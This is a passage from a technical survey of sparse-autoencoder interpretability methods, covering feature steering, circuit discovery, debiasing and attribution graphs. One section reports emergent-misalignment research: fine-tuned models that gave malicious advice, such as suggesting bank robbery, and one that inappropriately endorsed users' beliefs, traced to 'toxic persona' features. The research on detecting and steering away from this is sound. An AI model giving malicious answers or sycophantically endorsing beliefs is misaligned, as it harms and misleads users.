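In this classification, a feature is semantic if its top tokens are similar in spelling, have similar embeddings, and stand out clearly from the rest. The cut-offs are medians from one calibration layer, so the share of semantic features depends partly on that choice. A language model's labels, given only the tokens, closely matched the classification, but the comparison left out borderline features.

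About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 are semantic under the decoder reading, with more of them in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features are semantic in the early layers, but over 50% are in the last. The encoder reading gives nearly the reverse for Llama, with many semantic features early on and very few after the first third. The likely reason is that Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, while Llama uses two different ones. A direction that represents "the model has just read *primary*" can therefore also look like a prediction of "primary" in Gemma, but need not in Llama. Arad and colleagues' input score relies on the decoder, so it would probably miss many of Llama's early detectors.

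Liu and Deng tested the decoder reading by ablation. In each of 16 layers across the two larger models, they sampled 100 semantic features and ran the model on each feature's top-activating text, stopping where the feature peaked. They ablated the feature and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature active at the same position, with a decoder direction of nearly the same length. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for semantic features and 0.02–0.13 for the controls. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs.

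This comparison favors the semantic feature, because Liu and Deng scored both features on the semantic feature's top token. They chose that token because the semantic feature's decoder points toward it, and they had no reason to expect the control to affect it. They also measured the change across the whole vocabulary using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The medians were 0.02–0.38 for semantic features and 0.0001–0.005 for controls, so the choice of token can't explain the whole gap.

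Liu and Deng also matched the controls to the semantic features by the length of their decoder directions but not by activation, and the KL figures do not correct for this disadvantage to the controls. They tested each semantic feature on the text where it was most active, while its control only had to be active there. If the semantic feature had an activation of 60 and the control 3, ablating the semantic feature removed a vector twenty times as long. The experiment is good evidence that decoder weights predict which token a strongly active feature will affect, but it doesn't establish that non-semantic features matter less at equal activation.

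Many features may instead affect where the model's attention goes. An attention head compares a query from one position with a key from each earlier position, and a higher match means more attention. If f_i is a feature's activation at the querying position and f′_j is another's at the position it looks back to, Liu and Deng show that their match is

$$\sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f'_j\, s_{ij} + \text{terms from the constant vector}$$

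ignoring normalisation and the error term. The weights determine s_ij, the potential for features i and j to attract each other, and the activations determine how much of that potential the model uses. A pair with large activations contributes nothing if s_ij is zero.

Liu and Deng looked for features that would direct at least 95% of a head's attention to ten other features in the dictionary. By this standard, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama. Ablating such a feature changed the head's attention far more than ablating a control did, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161. The controls were again matched only on decoder length, and the comparison used the head that best suited the specialist. The weight-based test also makes every feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a small fraction is active on any real prompt. It covers only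 the next layer, so it would miss features that later heads use.

### Do activation statistics find features that steer?

Researchers usually choose features for steering by comparing activations on texts with and without the desired behaviour and keeping the k features that differ most. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four statistics of this kind on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, and all four were useful. On a task that required changing a text's sentiment, steering with the selected features raised Llama's success rate from 38% to between 45% and 66%.

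The rankings were far from optimal. As k rose from 100 to 1,500, success usually climbed and then levelled off or fell, so the lower-ranked features added little or did harm. The researchers also kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from those ranked roughly 50th to 150th. Some of the 32 draws beat the plain top 100, although a few might have done so by luck. Their own method replaces some chosen features with ones that point in similar directions to the top-ranked features. It improved results in all 24 combinations of model, task and statistic, but by a median of only about 1.2 percentage points. Activation statistics seem reasonable for choosing a group of a hundred features, which is easier than finding the one feature that matters most.

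In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison for single features in a different kind of model, a planner that uses one front-facing camera. They trained SAEs on the planner, edited the camera images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. Separately, they raised each feature by hand and measured the change in braking. Among the features that responded most to an edit, the two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases and were only weakly correlated, at 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variance in the other.

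The features could still have contributed substantially to the braking despite a weak correlation. To first order, an edit's effect on braking is the sum, over all features, of the change in activation times the sensitivity of braking to that feature. Even a weak correlation between these two quantities can add up over many features. However, it makes the size of a feature's response to a stop sign a poor guide to how strongly that feature controls the brakes. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some visually responsive features "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

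The arrangement of decoder directions predicts steering somewhat better. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) measured the smallest push along a feature's direction that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In the Gemma 2 conditions that met the paper's quality criteria, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller pushes (rank correlations from −0.29 to −0.55). The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, at about −0.2, and absent in Qwen3 8B among the features that responded at all. The correlation between a feature's activations and those of other features did not reliably predict the required push.

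Khan and colleagues think that pushing along one direction also pushes along similar ones, so when a feature is in a crowded region, its neighbours add to the steering effect. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. If this explanation is right, part of a steering effect comes from a group of features rather than from the selected one. The experiment didn't include pushes along random directions, so it is unclear how much of the rise in refusals any large push would cause. In Llama, all 300 features eventually passed the threshold.

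### Shortlist by activation, then steer

Safety researchers combine the two kinds of evidence when they look for the cause of bad behaviour. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. One of the resulting models suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make quick money.

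Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 prompts. Testing every feature by steering would have taken too much compute, so they ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and kept the top 1,000. They then added each feature's decoder direction at every token of GPT-4o and graded the answers. For the most promising features, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This left ten features that could make GPT-4o misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction could make misaligned models behave better.

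The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. Its activation increase was the tenth largest among 2.1 million features, so the shortlist worked well here. The effects held across several misaligned models, which makes it unlikely that the ten passed a thousand noisy tests by chance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open-weight models. Steering single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and also brought misaligned models back close to their normal rate of misaligned answers.

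The steering step guards against features that merely accompany the behaviour, but it cannot recover a feature left off the shortlist. Ranking features by how much their activation increased, for example, misses those that matter because they have become weaker. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examines the feature whose activation fell most, which it associates with the model's normal assistant persona. Raising that feature's activation reduced misalignment to below 1%, a larger reduction than steering any other feature produced.

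In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) shortlisted features by attribution instead of by change in activation. They collected 35 pairs of answers from one misaligned model, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature had favoured the bad one. The estimate used the full hidden state's component along the feature's decoder direction, so it could count that direction even when the encoder had set the feature to zero. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately.

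One feature ranked first in attribution for both behaviours and had the strongest effects when raised, increasing misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. A language model described the texts that most activated it as long-form political argument, but described the text generated under steering as provocative and incendiary, often with violent rhetoric. An auditor who relied on the first description might well have overlooked the feature.

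Developers and academic groups used variants of this procedure in 2026. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked features by activation on the faulty answer, found a highly active one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. This is a useful fix, but it gives limited evidence about why the model switched. A feature for Chinese would be active on Chinese text whatever the cause, and suppressing it might block Chinese output without affecting that cause.

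Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for features in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the default assistant from role-played characters. They first filtered features by how often, and in which settings, each one was active. In the middle of the three layers they studied, this cut 31,357 features to 225. They then steered each remaining feature up and down by twice its peak activation, and required a language model to find a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two conditions. Filtering by activation made the search manageable, and steering provided the evidence about effects.

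### What a feature can do and what it did

To first order, steering changes the output by a feature's gradient term times a push that the researcher picks, whereas the feature's contribution to the original output is its gradient term times its activation. Suppose feature E has an activation of 0.2 and a gradient term of 0.9, while feature F has an activation of 12 and a gradient term of 0.25. E contributes 0.18 and F contributes 3. If the output stayed linear, a push of 20 would change it by 18 for E and by 5 for F, so steering would rank E above F even though F contributes more to the original output.

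Khan and colleagues selected 75 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and 59 of them did not activate on any of 99 reference prompts. All but two of the 75 raised refusals when steered on prompts from the same source. At least 57 features could therefore produce refusals even though they were inactive on the reference prompts, where ablating them would have changed nothing. The features in Bal's toy network that steered well but never fired for their concept are a more extreme case.

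Dupre la Tour and Mossing make the same distinction between ranking features by gradient and ranking them by attribution. The gradient finds the features that could do most to cause an answer, while attribution also requires the feature's direction to be present. They recommend computing attribution on answers the model itself wrote, since the aim is to explain what actually happened. But they tested the attribution shortlist by steering, which depends mainly on the gradient term. They did not compare it with a shortlist based on the gradient alone, which might have done just as well.

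Suppressing a feature in a misbehaving model comes closer to showing what the feature did, because the experiment starts from its natural activation. However, subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation well below zero, and the behaviour may then disappear because the model is responding to the reversed direction. A tighter test of the toxic persona feature would lower it only to its level in the original GPT-4o and measure how much of the misalignment went away. It would also help to compare the result with equally large pushes along other directions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did by plotting the typical range of effects for random features.

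If steering a feature has no effect, that is not good evidence that the feature is irrelevant, either. Other features may do the same job, or the model's response may already have levelled off. The steering may also be applied to the wrong part of the text. Danilov and colleagues found early-layer features that made the model drop a role-played character and speak as an assistant, even in the middle of a conversation. The effect appeared only when the steering covered at least part of a user's message, so steering only during the model's reply would have shown no effect.

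## Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features

Steering and ablation usually test features one at a time, whereas a circuit is a claim about many features and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues designed a widely used method for finding circuits of SAE features. In its main form, the method uses activations only as differences between two inputs, so a very active feature can still be left out of the circuit.

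### Scoring features on a pair of inputs

The method needs SAEs at many points in a model, a measure m of the model's behaviour, and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. They trained separate SAEs, each with 32,768 features, for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For a pair such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".

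The algorithm first inserts the SAEs into the model. At each location, it replaces the hidden state with its exact decomposition into features, a constant vector and an error term, which leaves the model's output unchanged. The feature activations are now part of the model's computation, so an ordinary backward pass gives a gradient for each one. The error term has to stay constant during that pass. Otherwise it would cancel any small change in a feature, and every feature's gradient would be zero.

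The algorithm then runs the model on both inputs and stores the activations. One input is the clean input and the other is the patch input. The exact effect of a feature is the change in m when its clean activation takes its patch value. Attribution patching estimates this effect for all the features at once:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} \left(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

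It needs two forward passes and one backward pass. In the invented example below, "The teacher" is the clean input.

| Feature | Clean activation | Patch activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School occupations | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Nouns in general | 14 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Singular nouns | 6 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Plural nouns | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The feature for school occupations is the most active and has the largest gradient, but it scores zero because it is equally active on both inputs. It would still score zero if its activation were 2,000 on both inputs. The plural feature scores highest even though it is inactive on the clean input.

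Marks and colleagues average each feature's score over many pairs and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The threshold of 0.1 that they used for several circuits would exclude the general noun feature. Because the threshold applies to absolute values, the circuit also includes features that push the model towards the wrong verb.

When all the sentences follow one template, the same feature at two token positions counts as two separate nodes. In ordinary text, positions don't line up across examples, so the algorithm adds up each feature's scores over all positions. Opposite effects can then cancel out.

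### Where the simple estimate fails

Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 30 test sentences. The estimates were good for most features and error terms, but too low in the first layer's MLP and in the early layers of the residual stream. This is probably because an early feature's effect passes through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output.

Integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient over N points on the line between the two activations:

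$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = \left(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\alpha f^{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) f^{\text{patch}}}$$

Here α takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, and N was 10. In the earlier example, removing a feature with an activation of 8 lowered the output by 3. The simple estimate of that drop was 8 when a later part of the model computed max(0, f − 5) and 0 when it computed min(f, 3). The ten values of f run from 0 to 7.2. In the first case, the gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the predicted drop is 2.4. In the second case, the predicted drop is 3.2.

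The extra accuracy requires more compute. The algorithm can process all the features at one location together but must process successive layers separately, so the compute needed grows with both N and the depth of the model. This was feasible for a model with six layers.

### Scoring the connections

An edge runs from an upstream node u to a downstream node d. Its score estimates how much of u's effect on the output passes through d:

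$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot\left(u^{\text{patch}} - u^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Suppose patching raises u by 4, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 0.3. The edge then scores 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula uses the change in u, how d responds to u, and how the output responds to d, but not the size of d's own activation.

A residual-stream feature in one layer can affect a residual-stream feature in the next layer directly or through the attention and MLP features in between. When computing the direct edge, Marks and colleagues subtract the effect that passes through intermediate nodes, so they don't count it twice.

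Researchers have tested the edges less than the nodes. Faithfulness scores evaluate a chosen set of nodes, so a good score is little evidence that the edges between them are right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats edge attribution as a way to select candidates and recommends separate tests of each proposed dependency.

Testing features by intervention takes a lot of compute when the dictionary is large. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that intervention-based discovery on SAE features becomes impractical at these sizes, so it uses sparse regression to estimate the dependencies between features. On the related problem of choosing features, Guo and colleagues found that regression did worse than attribution.

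### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of unfinished sentence that the model had to continue with a verb in the right form.

| Structure | Example | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does |
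| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have |

The third is harder than it looks, because the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers".

They measured faithfulness on sentences that the search had not used. Averaged over the four structures, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's behaviour. The same search on neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. These figures leave out the first two of the six layers, which the evaluation kept intact because features there tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from the search sentences.

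Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient by itself, while completeness measures whether the rest of the model can perform the task without it. To measure completeness, Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit and computed the faithfulness of what remained, which should ideally be 0. Ablating a few of the top features eliminated the model's performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

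A circuit can score well on completeness while leaving out most of the mechanism. If a computation runs through a chain of ten features, removing any one of them stops it, so a "circuit" of just one of those features would look complete. Its faithfulness score would be low, however, because that feature can't do the task alone.

The circuit that Marks and colleagues describe in most detail covers subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. They set a fairly high threshold for including nodes, which left 86, so that they could label every one by hand. In their account, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. One pathway leads from these to features that promote matching verbs in general. A second pathway uses features that detect the boundaries of the relative clause, and carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.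 The circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase shares over 85% of its features with this one, so Pythia-70M seems to process the two structures in much the same way.

The algorithm is sensible, but the faithfulness of the 86 nodes is only 0.21, so about four-fifths of the behaviour disappears when the model can use only those nodes. The earlier figure of fewer than 100 nodes is an average over four structures, and this structure may need more nodes than the others. Either way, the circuit that reproduces the behaviour is not the one a person can read. The missing share presumably comes from many features whose individual effects fall below the threshold.

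Human raters found the high-scoring features easier to understand than others. On a 100-point scale, random SAE features received an average interpretability rating of 52.8, while the top 30 features for agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3. Neurons averaged about 30 whether or not they mattered for the task. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they may have had more practice at this kind of task than most people.

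### Error nodes

A circuit made only of features would leave out whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues therefore give each SAE's error term at each token position its own node and score it as they would a feature. Nobody can label such a node, but its score measures how much of the behaviour passes through the unexplained part of the hidden state.

Error nodes complicate the comparison with neurons. In Pythia-70M, each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, so three of them contain about as many numbers as 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons can't be compared fairly, and they report circuits without error nodes as well. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be.

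The quality of their SAEs may explain this. Replacing one layer's attention output with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.01–0.05, compared with 0.06–0.15 for an MLP output and 0.24–0.58 for the residual stream. The share of variance explained did not predict these differences. The SAE for the residual stream at layer 2 explained 96% of the variance but raised the loss by 0.55, while the one for the MLP at layer 1 explained only 85% and raised it by 0.06. Later layers get all their input from the residual stream, so even a small error there can raise the loss substantially.

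Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs. This makes the error nodes' share useful to report alongside any circuit, since a diagram of labelled features can look convincing even when much of the effect runs through unlabelled nodes.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If a circuit contains the features behind a behaviour, editing those features should change the behaviour. Marks and colleagues tried this with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's hidden states to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender.

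They then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's accuracy, using zero as the baseline because there was no natural second input to pair with each biography. For each feature, a person looked at the texts that activated it most and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated, which combines evidence about the feature's inputs and its effects. One feature was active on female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband" and "née". The person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated them.

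They tested the result on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on gender measures how often the classifier's answers still match gender, and 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
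| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. Retraining used the same biased data, but with the 55 features still ablated, the classifier could no longer easily relearn gender from it. The retrained classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

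This is good evidence that the ablated features carried the gender information the classifier was using. The evidence for human judgement is weaker than it looks from the table. Marks and colleagues point out that the features the person chose did as well as 55 features chosen by their measured effect on gender accuracy. But both methods picked 55 features from the same 67, so they must have agreed on at least 43. It would help to know how well 55 random features from the circuit would have done.

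The task may also be too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a classifier trained on a different model's token embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. With gender-related words deleted from the biased training data, it reached 92.7% on the balanced set, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Deleting words can evidently do the same job as ablating features here, although SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know in advance that gender is the problem. But SHIFT can succeed on this task as long as the SAE has features for words like "she", so its success is weak evidence that ablation could remove a more abstract concept.

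Marks and colleagues also applied the method without choosing a behaviour first. They took passages on which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the next token, grouped them by the model's internal state, and found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was always "to". Its circuit contained two mechanisms for predicting it, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and one for phrases like "They asked us to". They call evaluating these circuits an open problem.

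### In-context learning in a larger model

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied the method to Gemma 1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied how the model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should answer "slow". They used 23 such tasks, including translation, verb forms and naming capitals.

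Kharlapenko and colleagues had to change the original method to make it work. Every prompt followed the same pattern, an instruction and then a list of examples, so they grouped token positions by role (input word, arrow, output word and so on) and gave each feature one node per role. They also measured the model's predictions on every example after the first. When they scored only the last answer, useful features often appeared to harm the predictions on earlier examples, perhaps because features for copying earlier words mattered more to the last prediction.

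On average, circuits of 500 nodes reached a faithfulness of 0.6, and breaking a task required removing several hundred features. Verb agreement required far fewer nodes and far fewer removals. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, so the circuits describe how the second half of the model uses a task that earlier layers have begun to detect. Before layer 6, the estimated effects correlated poorly with the measured ones, and for the attention and MLP dictionaries the estimates became adequate only in the last third of the model. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is the quality of their SAEs, the harder task or the grouping of tokens.

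The circuits were specific to their tasks. When the researchers ablated the top features for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, most other tasks were largely unaffected. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as two kinds of translation.

Two types of feature stood out. Task-detection features are active where an example of the task has just been completed, with 97% of their total activation on output words. Task-execution features are active just before an answer is due, with 90% of their total activation on the arrows that precede answers. In ordinary text, an execution feature for antonyms fires on the "and" in "hot and cold". The location of the activations was a good clue to each feature's role, which the researchers then checked by intervention. Adding a single execution feature to a prompt without examples improved the model's predictions, usually on one task or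 a few related ones.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested the connection between the two types by ablating the detection features' directions, keeping the attention patterns fixed, and measuring how far the execution features' activations fell. The drop was substantial for most tasks but small for two of them, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Establishing an edge requires this kind of test, and activation is the right thing to measure because the claim is that one feature activates another.

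### Neurons with a better attribution method

The contrast between 100 features and 1,500 neurons was an important argument for using SAEs in circuit analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that much of this gap came from which coordinates were counted as neurons. An MLP expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity to each entry, and projects the result back down to the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons counted the coordinates after the projection as neurons. Those coordinates have no nonlinearity applied to them, so they are no more meaningful than the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the entries before the projection.

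They repeated the agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. At the same faithfulness, circuits made of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates after the projection. When nodes were selected using integrated gradients, the inner-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

RelP, a different attribution method, closed the remaining gap. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but simplifies the backward pass by treating attention patterns, the scale factors in normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. With these held constant, the computation is linear except at one step in Llama's MLPs, where each neuron's value is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each quantity by its gradient assigns 12 to both, for a total of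 24. RelP halves the gradient at this step so that the attributions add up to 12.

With RelP, circuits of about 200 inner neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needed one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients. It made little difference to circuits of SAE features. The neuron circuits also need no error nodes, because they use the model's own neurons.

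The comparison depends on which SAEs are used to represent SAEs in general. The main experiment used Llama Scope, whose features had only short-lived effects in ablations by Cho, Wu and colleagues. But Arora and colleagues found similar results with integrated gradients on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope. They also point out that an earlier comparison between neurons and transcoder features selected the neurons by activation instead of attribution, which may have made neurons look worse than they are.

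These neurons can be meaningful. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its usual value could change the answer from the capital to the state.

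That neuron has its effect through a negative activation. Neurons can take either sign, and the two signs often mean different things. One late-layer neuron in an agreement circuit is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A reader of a neuron circuit therefore needs two labels per neuron, and many of the automatic labels are vague. The first limitation Arora and colleagues list is that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. SAE features may still be easier to read than neurons, but they no longer have a clear advantage in circuit size.

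### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on the same tasks and models. One of its two tracks tests circuit discovery, including the attribution methods that feature circuits rely on. The circuits in this track consist of attention heads, MLPs and neurons, so the results provide no direct evidence about SAE features.

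The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the curve with two numbers:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here C_k is the circuit with a fraction k of the connections. CPR measures how well circuits perform the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far their behavior is from the full model's, and 0 is best. A circuit can score well on CPR but poorly on CMD if it outperforms the full model. On the two-names task in Gemma 2 2B, the best basic attribution method had a CPR of 3.2, so its circuits on average favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. These circuits lacked components that suppress the right answer, so a faithfulness score above 1 is a sign that a circuit is missing components.

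Attribution with integrated gradients did best overall. It approximates exact patching of each connection, but exact patching itself was sometimes much worse. On the two-names task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain its worse results. They also note that both methods measure each connection separately, and these measurements may not predict the effect of removing many connections at once.

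One method in the benchmark uses no gradients or interventions. It keeps a connection if the vector one component writes is very similar to the vector another component reads. Of the methods in the benchmark, it comes closest to judging relevance by activations alone. It beat random circuits in 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, usually by far less than attribution did, and was worse than random in the other 3.

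RelP's advantage mostly disappears here. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.08 for RelP, the same as simple attribution patching and slightly better than integrated gradients at 0.10. RelP seems to help more with individual neurons than with whole attention heads and MLPs.

A later competition on the same benchmark found that the stability of an attribution's sign matters too. Averaging, the usual remedy for instability, can hide changes of sign. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one team that recomputed the scores on many resamples of the data and discarded connections whose sign kept changing. Combined with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this produced circuits that matched the full model at least as well as those from the standard methods on most tasks. It did worse on multiple-choice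 questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.09 for simple attribution patching.

The second track of MIB does include SAE features. It tests whether a method can isolate a known variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so that changing the variable inside the model changes the answer as expected. The table gives the success rate in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers. The first two columns are for the position of the answer in two sets of questions, and the last two are for facts about a city.

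| What the method changes | Colour questions (%) | Science questions (%) | Continent (%) | Country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 77 | 76 | 75 | 57 |
| Selected coordinates | 63 | 63 | 66 | 53 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 54 | 64 | 49 |
| The whole hidden state | 44 | 43 | 48 | 49 |

The same training procedure selected the residual stream coordinates and the SAE features, and the coordinates did better in every column. The procedure can combine any number of coordinates, so an edit can work even if no single coordinate has a meaning of its own. It could combine SAE features just as freely, but they still gave less precise control. Makelov and colleagues similarly found that, on the two-names task, edits built from SAE features did worse than edits built from a handmade dictionary.

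Directions trained for the variable unsurprisingly did better, since their training targeted it. But they still did poorly on one variable, the carried digit in two-digit addition, which no method could isolate in Gemma. The models may not compute that variable, or may represent it in a form that no set of directions captures. In the later competition, nonlinear methods isolated variables considerably better than the linear ones had, which makes the second explanation plausible for at least some variables.

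## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

The SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues compare two inputs, so a feature that is equally active on both inputs scores zero. An attribution graph explains the model's answer to a single prompt. There is no second input to subtract, so the calculation uses each feature's full activation. Strong activation therefore tends to increase a feature's attribution, but the attribution also depends on the weights that connect the feature to the other active features.

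*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and presents graphs for an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several other groups have since reimplemented the method.

### A substitute for the MLPs

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With layer numbers as superscripts,

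$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

Here ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output, and each decoder matrix holds the directions that features from layer ℓ′ add to the estimate at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty that grows with each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vectors.

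Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

When the largest cross-layer transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original model predicted the right token, but with less than 80% confidence. Errors at early layers compound at later ones, so a graph of the modified model could describe a computation that ends in the wrong answer.

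Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale factors at the original model's values for that prompt. The result reproduces the original output exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

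### How edges add up

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

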